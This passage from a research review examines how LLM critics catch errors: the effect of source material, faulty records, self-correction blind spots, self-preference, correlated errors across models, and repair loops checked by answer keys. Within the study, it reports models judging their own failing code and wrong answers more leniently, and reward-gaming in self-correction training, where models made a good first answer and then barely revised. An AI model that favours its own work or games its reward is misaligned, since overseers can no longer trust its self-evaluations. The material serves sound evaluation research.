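A targeted question helps only if the critic has something to check the output against. A critic that saw only the formula P → V, without the club's English rule, could not find the mistake even if asked about unpaid members. Several experiments therefore vary what the critic can read while keeping the question the same. Others vary the actual or apparent author of the same text.

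### With and without the source

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that it could not determine the cost from them. Human annotators had marked this answer as contradicting its source. A critic that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in any of three runs, which is understandable because an assistant should decline to guess when information is missing. When the critic also saw the passages, it flagged the answer, because the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 to $500.

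The researchers tested three critics, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims from a collection of eleven datasets in which people had labelled whether a document supports a claim. Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini. Each critic judged every claim twice, with and without the document. Their balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The document made a difference of about 0.2, compared with about 0.02 for the choice of critic.

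A critic without the document can use only its own knowledge. A better-informed model might do well on claims about public facts, but it can't determine what three particular passages contained.

The source did not always help this much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on answers in a dialogue, and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On translations from English into two other languages, the share of errors the critic found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when it was given the English sentence.

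All three researchers work for a company called Hosho. Before running the experiments, they recorded 83 predictions in a private repository, each with a numerical threshold. They tested 81, and the results met the threshold for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed, but the contrast between critics with and without the source held up much better.

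Some of their other results depend on how they matched a critic's complaints to the errors that annotators had marked. In one experiment, when a language model did the matching, showing the critic the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. When a complaint only had to quote the faulty text to count as a match, the share fell from 95% to 92%. Critics without the source complain about so much of an answer that they quote most of the errors by accident. The result on the 1,100 claims avoids this problem because the critic gave a yes-or-no verdict that the researchers could compare directly with the human label.

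### Evidence for finding errors, requirements for limiting complaints

Kumar and colleagues also separated the effect of showing the critic the source from the effect of stating the requirements. On 166 answers to questions like the one about the house, they varied whether the critic saw the question, the source, and a list of requirements that defined what counted as a defect. They then averaged the effect of each over all combinations of the other two.

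Showing the critic the source accounted for the entire gain in detection, raising the share of marked errors it found by 32 percentage points. Showing it the requirements did most to reduce false alarms, removing about 3.6 false complaints per faultless answer. Showing it the question improved neither. This difference makes sense because the critic can find the price range in the passage but can't learn from the passage whether an overcautious tone is a fault. However, the researchers arrived at this pattern after their original prediction, which also included the type of checker, had failed, and it comes from a single run on one dataset.

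The critic found almost as many errors when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, as when it saw the full source (90.8% compared with 92.7%). False complaints rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per faultless answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints to 2.88 but lowered detection by half a point. Making the critic restate the source before judging lowered its accuracy on summaries from 0.700 to 0.665, although the restatements were mostly faithful.

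### Reference answers and irrelevant sources

Many developers already have a reference answer for each test question, so they might give the critic that answer instead of the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on news summaries, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic and one human-written summary of each article as the reference. The 95% in the third row follows from the other figures they report.

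| What the critic saw besides the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| The reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Giving the critic only the reference summary helped no more than giving it nothing, and giving it both the reference and the article removed most of the benefit of the article alone. This is probably because two good summaries of an article include different facts. If a sentence is accurate but the reference omits that fact, the critic reports the sentence as unsupported, apparently even when it also has the article and the article contains the fact. The researchers suspect that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they did not test this.

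A reference answer helped the critic when each question had only one correct answer. On 500 pairs of short answers, the critic's balanced accuracy was 0.645 unaided, 0.852 with a passage of supporting knowledge and 0.919 with the reference answer. Part of the reference's advantage over the passage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference and the critic can hardly flag it. The share of wrong answers caught is a fairer comparison, and it differed less, at 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage.

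The researchers also gave the critic a source of about the same length from a different question. The share of marked errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, but false complaints also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per faultless answer. The critic was just making more complaints, and some of the extra ones matched real errors. With the right source, it found 92% of marked errors and made 7.5 false complaints per faultless answer. Mixing up to ten irrelevant documents with the right source lowered detection by only two to five points.

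Even showing a critic the question can lead it to flag more correct answers if it has no evidence to check them against. On the short answers, a critic without the passage flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw only the answer and 54% when it also saw the question. The critic may have used the question to produce its own answer and compared the given answer with that. This is a guess, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

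### A record with gaps

Source material may be incomplete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) studied answers that cite an out-of-date document. They used internet standards, whose publisher keeps an index of which ones replace which. The critic saw the answer and the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents, from which the researchers had cut any sentence announcing the replacement. In some conditions it also saw a line from a record of replacements.

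When the record was correct, each of the four critics caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A program that looked up each citation in the record would have caught all 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each critic caught.

| Critic | No record, only the texts | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Same record, labelled an unverified note | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
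|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every critic did worse with the faulty record than with no record, although it had the same two texts in both cases. In 75 of the 77 misses under the "in force" line, the critic raised no objection at all. The line "No replacement recorded" was true, but it hurt performance nearly as much as the "in force" line. The critics seem to have taken their answer to the targeted question from the record before looking at the documents.

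With warnings, three of the critics caught most of the errors that the faulty record had made them miss, but false alarms came back too. The test included 48 correct answers citing a document that a newer one had updated without replacing. GPT-5.5 wrongly called eight of these answers outdated when it had only the texts, none when it had the faulty record, and eight again when it had the record with a warning. The record was right about all 48, so the warning apparently made the critic disregard the record altogether, when it should have weighed it against the texts.

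Critics that read the texts with no record also made mistakes. They wrongly flagged updates only when the two documents had nearly the same title, and they missed more of the replacements whose titles differed. They may have relied largely on how closely the documents resembled each other.

When the researchers added "the record and the evidence disagree" to the list of possible objections, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 faults. The other models each used it at most three times, so the reply format explains some of Gemini's failure to report faults but little of theirs. The numbers are small and all come from one collection of documents, though a second random choice of deletions produced similar losses. A developer could avoid the problem by having a program do the lookup and showing the critic only the texts.

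### The same error in someone else's message

A critic may also respond to an error differently depending on whose error it appears to be. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake in two places. In one condition, a user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's own reply already reads "The answer is 3". The model could continue, but it stops there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the same model corrects the answer to 2.

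Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is in its own reply instead of a user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in a user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics.

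The researcher planted the errors behind that figure. Nobody asked the model to check its own reply, whereas in the second condition it had a new message to answer. The figure therefore does not mean that models overlook two thirds of their mistakes because they wrote them. Changing the apparent author also did not lead models to catch most of the errors they had made themselves. When Tsui took such errors, which the models had left uncorrected, and put them in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. They missed the rest in both positions, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to catch them.

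Still, the planted errors show that a model can fail to correct a mistake even when it is able to. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common training sets for ordinary chat models, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two large sets of text from reasoning models, the median numbers of such words were 30 and 170. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

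In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), models wrote fixes for software bugs and then rated how likely each fix was to be correct. The project's tests determined which fixes worked. When models gave the rating in a new conversation, the chance that a random working fix got a higher rating than a random failing one was 0.99. It was 0.92 when the request for a rating followed in the same conversation, and 0.89 when the model wrote the fix and the rating in one reply. The ratings of failing fixes rose the most.

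The drop appeared when a model judged its own code in the conversation where it had written it. Telling a critic in a new conversation that it had written the code made little difference. The format also mattered little when the code came from a different model, with the figure staying at 0.99. A developer who tests a critic on a fixed set of other models' outputs would therefore not notice the problem.

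### Reviewing in a fresh session

The obvious remedy is to start a new session and show the critic only the finished text. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces written by Claude Opus 4.6, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them in four ways. The scores are percentages, and precision is the share of complaints that matched a planted error.

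| Review | Planted errors found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 27.1 | 31.5 | 28.6 |
| Original session, first review | 28.3 | 26.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 21.8 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat reviewing a second time in the old one. Its advantage over a single review in the old session was only 1.5 points of F1, which chance could easily explain. The first version of the paper had reported a significant advantage over the single review too, based on one of three runs. Song later excluded a run of same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the results file, so nobody could confirm that the model had produced them.

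The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Khullar and colleagues used the models' own failed fixes. In Song's test, separate sessions had inserted the errors, so the reviewing model was not looking at mistakes it had just made. Song's automatic scoring may also have underrated the new sessions' reviews, which were often in English while the answer key was in Korean. Showing the critic only the text in a new session is easy, and in both studies it worked at least as well as reviewing in the original session.

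### Do critics prefer their own work?

A model can favor its own answers even when it judges them in a fresh session. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected wrong answers to questions about medical images from six models, then had each model judge all of them in a fresh session, without being told which model had written them. Critics were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it, even after the paper adjusted for how lenient each critic was overall and how convincing each model's errors were.

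Precise criteria do not remove self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) turned the hidden tests for programming problems into yes-or-no questions and had 12 models judge whether each program would pass. GPT-5 wrongly passed failing code about 20 times as often when the code was its own as when it came from unrelated models. For the two Claude models the ratio was about 1.7 to 1.8, and one large Qwen model was slightly stricter with its own code than with other models' code. On a set of simple formatting rules, such as "no commas", most ratios were just above 1, and only two of the 12 were statistically significant.

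GPT-5 was also the most accurate critic on the programming problems, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A very accurate critic can have a high ratio because it makes so few errors about other models' code. On medical conversations, where no program could check the verdicts, GPT-5 scored itself about four points higher on a 100-point scale than a panel of models did, after adjusting for its general strictness. A difference of that size could easily change a ranking of leading models.

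Apparent self-preference may have causes other than favouritism. As with the voting rule, a model may repeat its own misreading when it checks the work, or it may be guessing because the problem is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for guessing in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions on which a critic's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the critic chose its own. They then replaced the critic's answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. If the critic chose the replacement just as often, its original choice was not evidence of self-preference.

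Across reproductions of four earlier studies, an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also occurred with the other model's answer, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. A larger share of the self-preference remained in larger models. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6%, of which 4.9 points remained after the comparison. For Qwen2.5-32B, 11.9 of 22.3 points remained. Most of the models were from 2024 or earlier, so it is hard to say what the share would be now.

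The remedy depends on why the critic is wrong. A critic that reads the problem differently may help if the first is repeating its own misreading, but if the first is guessing because the question is hard, another critic of the same ability will guess too.

Hiding the author's name seems to accomplish little. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every critic ranked its own medical answers higher than outside critics ranked them, and revealing who had written each answer reduced this difference by about 8%. The study compared each critic's rankings with other models' opinions rather than with the truth, so some critics may have been right about their own answers. Pombal and colleagues had more success with a majority vote among critics from five model families, which reduced but did not eliminate self-preference on the formatting rules.

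### Errors that different models share

Using a different model as the critic avoids self-preference, but it helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reuses the 30 texts with planted errors and adds reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models. GPT-5.4 scored an F1 of about 32%, not significantly above the 28.6% for Opus in a new session.

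One review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus found 42.7%. On the texts where all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that was not significant. Most of the gain over two Opus reviews may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside reviewer, did not help, scoring between 24% and 27%.

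Opus and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. On average, two Opus sessions shared 52% of the planted errors that either one found, compared with 46% for Opus and GPT-5.4. Opus did better on code, while GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials, with an F1 of about 41% against Opus's 24.5%. A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. About 7% of the outside reviewers' false alarms, by a rough keyword count, were claims that some feature or tool did not exist.

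Evidence from other tasks suggests that models share many errors. Song cites *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covered more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, which weakens the case for pairing two leading models.

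*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same problem between language models and decision models, which are a cheaper and faster way to apply a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when instructed to watch for the kind of misreading that the decision model's vendor warns about. Some of these apparent errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters, and a third critic would not fix those. But the leading critics that Peng and colleagues tested made mostly different errors, so how much a second model adds probably has to be measured on the task itself.

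### What changes with reasoning models

The blind spot that Tsui measured is largely absent in reasoning models. When an error was planted in its own reply, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time with reasoning off and 89.4% of the time with reasoning on. For some reasoning models the blind spot was slightly negative, meaning they recovered more often from errors in their own replies than from errors in a user's message.

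Khullar and colleagues found that reasoning models also favor their own finished work. Changing how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason made no consistent difference to this bias when it rated the security risk of its own code. More reasoning effort also did not reduce self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' test on formatting rules. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), a reasoning version of Qwen3 had the strongest self-preference of any critic on open-ended writing, but that is only one model, and its preference may have causes other than reasoning.

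These results are compatible if reasoning training mainly teaches a model to catch mistakes while it is still working on an answer. By the time the model is asked to judge a finished answer, it may already have reasoned its way to the mistake. On the rubrics in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, errors also remained correlated between language models when they used high reasoning effort and when the researchers switched to each vendor's more capable model.

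## Repair loops scored by an exact checker

Critics often repeat the mistakes of the models they judge, so a repair loop needs an outside scorer. Suppose a critic wrongly requires the club's voting formula to mention the date of payment. It rejects V → P, the reviser adds the date, and the critic passes the result. The critic's verdicts count this as a repair, but the loop has replaced a correct formula with a wrong one. A second language model might make the same mistake and also count the change as an improvement.

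An exact checker or an answer key avoids this problem. But some experiments use the key to guide the loop as well as to score it, which can produce gains that nobody could reproduce without the key.

### GPT-4 and the coloured graphs

Colouring a graph means giving each point a colour so that no two connected points share a colour. Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, asked GPT-4 to colour 100 small graphs of 10 to 17 points each. It coloured 16 correctly at the first attempt. The researchers then had GPT-4 check each colouring, list any conflicts and try again, for up to 15 rounds. After this loop, one of the 100 colourings was correct.

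GPT-4 approved a colouring and stopped the loop in only four cases, and all four colourings were wrong. In 40 other cases, it produced a correct colouring at some point but did not approve it. In 39 of these, it reported conflicts that did not exist and ended with a wrong answer. In the remaining case, the correct colouring became the final answer only because the rounds had run out.

In a separate test, GPT-4 judged 500 colourings, of which 118 were correct. It accepted 30, and only five of those were correct. It therefore rejected about 93% of the incorrect colourings (its detection rate) and about 96% of the correct ones (its false-alarm rate), for a balanced accuracy of 0.49. ChatGPT had the opposite fault in *Self-Refine*, approving nearly everything.

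The researchers also varied who wrote the feedback and who decided when to stop.

| Feedback | Who stopped the loop | Correct colourings (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt | – | 16 |
| GPT-4's critique | GPT-4 | 1 |
| GPT-4's critique | Program | 40 |
| "Incorrect", one real conflict, or all real conflicts | Program | about 40 in each case |
| None, 15 separate attempts | Program | 40 |

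When a program decided when to stop, GPT-4's critiques, which were often false, worked about as well as a complete list of the real conflicts. Fifteen separate attempts with no feedback worked equally well. Those attempts were a resampling control, which measures how much a loop would gain from more attempts alone. In this experiment, extra attempts and a reliable way to recognise success explain the whole gain.

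Fixing one conflict in a graph colouring can easily create another, so even an accurate critique is hard to use. Feedback may matter more on other tasks or with newer models.

### Letting the answer key stop the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that several well-known successes also depended on an outside signal. In the experiments they re-examined, including *Reflexion*, the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the answer key. They ran up to two rounds of review and revision with this rule, and then again with the model deciding whether to change its answer.

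| Model and questions | First answer | After the loop, key stops it | After two rounds, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, facts from several sources | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, facts from several sources | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

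With the answer key, the loop retries only wrong answers and never changes a right one, so even random guesses raise accuracy. The common-sense questions have five options, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options after each wrong answer would fix half of its errors in two tries. GPT-3.5 would then reach about 88%, close to the 89.7% it reached with self-correction.

Without the key, all six scores fell. GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy under three different wordings of the review prompt. Some of these losses are tiny, since half a percentage point is one question in a sample of 200, but GPT-3.5's score on common sense fell sharply. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suspect that asking for a review pushes the model towards another option. A prompt such as "find problems with your answer" also implies that the answer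 has problems. Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 43.5% on arithmetic after one round with a prompt to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% with a prompt to verify whether the answer was correct.

A loop can also look better than it is when it is compared with a method that generates fewer responses. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated arithmetic problems for two rounds wrote nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy, up from 76.7% for a single answer. A majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. Unlike the graph-colouring control, which needed a program to pick out the correct attempt, a majority vote needs no answer key, so anyone can use it in place of a loop.

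Huang and colleagues also measured the effect of a weak first prompt. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a text that used 20 to 30 given words. The original first prompt didn't clearly require all of them, and the loop raised coverage from 44.0% to 67.0% with seven calls to the model. When the researchers stated the requirement clearly in the first prompt, a single call reached 81.8%. Running the loop on those better drafts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

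The answer key can also inform the critique. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, gave eight small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) their own wrong solutions along with the right answers. Each model wrote itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, then tried the question again. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 percentage points, even though the models retried only questions they had missed and so could not lose any right answers. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the hint. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, partly because the models began to repeat themselves or continue the problem text.

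### Five kinds of feedback on the same responses

Kumar and colleagues, who also compared critics with and without source material, ran a closed-loop experiment with a control that many earlier studies lacked, in which the model is told to revise but gets no critique. They used prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format or the use of certain keywords. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B wrote 1,080 responses, which had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. Each model then revised its own responses once, and the program checked the results.

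Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the critiques. If it found no fault in a response, the response stayed as it was.

| Feedback to the reviser | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| Before any revision | 84% |
| Critique by a critic that saw only the response | 70% |
| Critique by a critic that also saw the instruction | 88% |
| The same, but limited to naming types of requirement | 85% |
| No critique, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
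| A perfect list of unmet requirements, from the program | 90% |

When the critic saw only the response, its critiques led to 90 repairs and 331 breakages, while the bare instruction to revise led to 98 repairs and 56 breakages. In both cases the reviser fixed about a third of the unmet requirements, but it broke 24% of the met ones after the critiques and 4% after the bare instruction. The bare instruction could help because the reviser still had the original task and could reread it.

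Of the 331 broken requirements, the critic had wrongly flagged 185. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the reviser broke while changing something else. A loop can therefore do more damage than the critic's false alarms account for.

Few developers would hide the whole task from a critic, so Kumar and colleagues later tested a more realistic case in which the critic saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and wording. This can happen when a company puts such rules in a system prompt that the critic never receives. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell by 8.0 points, which was 13.9 points worse than the bare instruction. Two repeats gave losses of 8.0 and 8.4 points. Showing the critic a random 63% of the requirements was nearly as good as showing it all of them, with gains of 4.2 and 4.8 points respectively.

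The critic that saw the full instruction was not clearly better than no critic. It scored about one point higher than the bare instruction on the full set and about one point lower on the subset. It also raised many false alarms. In one run, its written critiques flagged 52% of the requirements that the responses already met, although the revised responses evidently still met most of them.

Kumar and colleagues then changed the critic's question from whether the response was good to whether it satisfied every requirement in the instruction. False alarms on met requirements fell from 55.3% to 40.5%, and the loop revised 228 responses instead of 275. But the final gain was 5.5 points with the narrower question and 6.5 with the general one, a difference that chance could explain. The narrower question improved the critic but not the loop, perhaps because the reviser could already check the instruction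 on its own. The question also did not name each requirement, whereas the clinical pipeline named each fact.

### Three rounds instead of one

On the same subset, the responses initially met 85.1% of their requirements. With the critic that saw only the response, this share fell to 73.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 68.3% after three. With the critic that saw the instruction, it rose by 4.8 points in the first round, 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third, to about 92.6%. With a perfect list of faults, it reached 93.1%.

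The bare instruction reached about 91% at first but fell to 89.9% by the end of the third round, so the informed critic may be more useful over several rounds than in one. This is likely because a response stays unchanged when the critic finds no fault, whereas the bare instruction calls for changes every time. The critic's advantage disappeared under two changes to the method. Its reports had pooled three readings of each response, and with a single reading the loop ended at 87.4%. When the researchers acted only on faults that two versions of the critic both reported, the loop ended at 89.3%.

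### Factual questions and arithmetic

Kumar and colleagues repeated the single-round experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on two other datasets. On factual questions, the uninformed critic received the question but not the supporting text. On school arithmetic, it received the solution but not the problem. The perfect feedback indicated only that an answer was wrong.

| Feedback | Factual questions | School arithmetic |
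|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 77% | 88% |
| Critic without the source material | 73% | 85% |
| Critic with the source material | 78% | 86% |
| No critique, just an instruction to revise | 74% | 69% |
| Perfect feedback | 81% | 91% |

The arithmetic scores are exact because the answers were checked against an answer key. The factual scores are slightly less certain because, when an answer was worded differently from the key, a small language model judged whether the two matched.

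The bare instruction, which had helped with instruction following, was by far the worst feedback for arithmetic. It led Llama to spoil 69 of its 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can reread an instruction to see what it missed, but has nothing new to consult about a finished calculation. Evaluations should compare a repair loop with both revising without a critique and leaving the draft unchanged, since either baseline can be the stronger one.

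Gemini's critiques barely improved when it was shown the arithmetic problem. Only about 20% of its complaints were justified, and its repair loop fixed 23 solutions and broke 29. On factual questions, the uninformed critic did no more damage than the bare instruction. The evidence that blind feedback is worse than none therefore comes from the instruction-following tasks.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was a much better critic. With the source material, its critiques raised scores by 7.1 points on instruction following, 15.7 on factual questions and 5.7 on arithmetic. Without it, they lowered the same scores by 9.2, 7.3 and 3.7 points. Each change went in the same direction in two further runs. The researchers added this test after their planned experiments, but the repeats make a fluke unlikely.

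These gains are good evidence that a prompted critic can improve another model's work. But they may not come from describing faults, because Haiku is a stronger model than the Llama reviser and its critiques could contain the answer. In another experiment in the same paper, Llama answered 92.6% of factual questions correctly when its own prompt included the supporting text, about the same as the loop with Haiku. Giving the source directly to the reviser might therefore work as well as giving it to a critic, and would take fewer model calls.

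### CorrectBench and critics with tools

Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, reached a more favourable conclusion with CorrectBench, a benchmark of 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions. Averaged over nine models, *Self-Refine* raised accuracy from 75.1% to 81.8% on competition mathematics and from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions about the facts in its draft, reached 79.3% on the mathematics and 37.4% on GPQA. On three difficult sets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with this method corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and changed 7.5% of its right ones to wrong.

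A loop with those rates would be useful, but the first answers in CorrectBench look suspiciously poor. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing should score about 25%, well above the average score for first answers. QwQ-32B scored only 63.4% on school arithmetic in CorrectBench, though it scored 85% on competition problems in the *MarkovScale* experiments. If some first answers failed because the model ran out of space or used the wrong format, a second pass could fix them without finding any error in the reasoning.

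The arithmetic results fit this explanation. Chain-of-Verification raised scores by an average of 5.8 points, but nearly 90% of the total gain came from QwQ-32B and GPT-3.5, the two models with the lowest initial scores. Asking the models to reason step by step, with no correction, raised scores by 5.5 points.

An answer key may also have guided some of the loops. In the published example of *Reflexion*, the model submits an answer and receives the message "Answer is CORRECT". If the same message decided which questions the model retried, the loop could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Tie and colleagues attribute the success of this version of *Reflexion* to its external tools. A version without tools lost 10 to 19 points of accuracy on five of its six sets. Using an answer key in the loop could explain this difference just as well as the tools.

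CorrectBench also has no resampling control with an equal budget, so extra attempts could account for some of the gains. Its scoring was not always exact either, because people or GPT-4o judged ambiguous or incomplete answers.

Three of the methods give the critic tools. RARR searches the web for evidence and edits the draft to match it, RATT retrieves text while it builds an answer, and CRITIC uses a search engine or runs code. RARR improved the average score on all seven sets, by 18.3 points on GPQA and by 0.6 to 7.7 on the others. But a web search can also find a public benchmark's answers, which would in effect give the critic a hidden answer key.

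Some details make the tool results hard to rely on. In the published example of RARR on arithmetic, the revised text reads "Default revision text", and the score counts the original answer as a success. For CRITIC, the main results show an average loss of nine points on school arithmetic, but the appendix figures for each of the nine models average to no change.

### Training a model to correct itself

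Using an answer key is legitimate in training, because the model can learn from the key and then work without it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind trained models this way in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using a method called SCoRe. (They are a different group from the Kumar and colleagues who ran the experiment with five kinds of feedback.) The model answers a problem, is told in a prompt that there might be an error, and answers again without writing a separate critique.

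Simpler training failed in two ways. Models trained on a fixed set of corrections got better at fixing the mistakes in that set, but not their own new ones. Other models learned to give the best first answer they could and then barely change it, which earns as much reward in training as real correction.

SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing how it writes first answers, so it keeps making mistakes to practise on. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

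bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and α is a positive constant. Correcting a wrong answer therefore adds a bonus of α, making a right answer wrong subtracts α, and a revision that doesn't change whether the answer is right gets no bonus.

| Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 competition problems | First answer | Second answer | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
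|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Trained on pairs of wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. The paper's headline improvement of 15.6 points is the change from losing 11.2 points on the second attempt to gaining 4.4. More than 14 of those points come from spoiling fewer right answers, and about one from fixing more wrong ones. On programming problems, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, SCoRe also increased repairs, from 7.9% to 15.2% of all problems. Accuracy rose from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second.

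SCoRe also outperforms stronger controls. A model trained in the same way on single attempts reached 61.8% on the competition problems. SCoRe's second answer was 2.6 points better, though it required writing two answers. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote over separate attempts gained 7.4 points, while using half the solutions for first attempts and half for corrections gained 10.5. The loops that Huang and colleagues tested without an answer key did no better than separate attempts when both used the same number of solutions.

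The experiment covered only one round of correction, on tasks where a program can supply the reward, so it doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to clinical notes or essays. Tsui found, by planting errors, that later reasoning models do much of their correcting before they finish an answer, which may leave less for a second pass to do. In CorrectBench, Chain-of-Verification raised DeepSeek-V3's score on GPQA by 20.8 points but lowered its scores on competition mathematics by 12.3 points and on programming by 9.1.

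CorrectBench also includes models trained for correction, but it compares several different models with a single baseline, so it cannot isolate the effect of the training. One of them, SuperCorrect, scored 84.3% on school arithmetic against a baseline of 56.8%, but it is built on Qwen2.5-Math, which already specialises in mathematics.

### When to stop and when to go back

In the graph-colouring study, the loop's success depended almost entirely on what decided when to stop. A loop with an exact checker can also keep its best draft, so it never ends with a worse draft than its first.

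Without a checker, the simplest protection is to limit the number of rounds. In the experiment on instruction following, the informed critic gave nearly all of its benefit in the first two rounds, and stopping sooner would have reduced the harm from the uninformed one. Acting on only the most serious complaint cut the uninformed critic's damage from 10.1 points to 3.8, but using that critic was still harmful.

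Another option is rollback, which means returning to an earlier draft if a revision seems worse. Wu, Liu and Shu (2026), in *CyberCorrect*, tested a loop that gives every draft an error score. The score combines disagreement among five new solutions to the same problem, the model's stated confidence in each step, and a check that each step follows from the one before. The loop applies these rules:

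- Stop if the error score changes by less than 0.05, or after three revisions.
- If the answer returns to what it was two rounds earlier, choose the draft with the lowest error score.
- If the error score rises by more than 0.1, go back to the previous draft.

On 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4's accuracy was 58.4% with no correction, 73.6% with Chain-of-Verification (the best of the other methods), and 79.8% with all the rules. Without rollback it was 77.1%, so rollback seems to have helped a little. However, the researchers had GPT-4 generate most of the test by planting errors of the same types their system looks for. On an existing set of competition problems, the advantage over Chain-of-Verification was smaller, 59.6% to 56.4%.

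Wu and colleagues also report that their system reduced "overshoot", or corrections that make an answer worse, by 41%. But they count an overshoot whenever the system's own error score rises, so the critic is scoring its own loop. The figure does not show how many right answers the loop made wrong.

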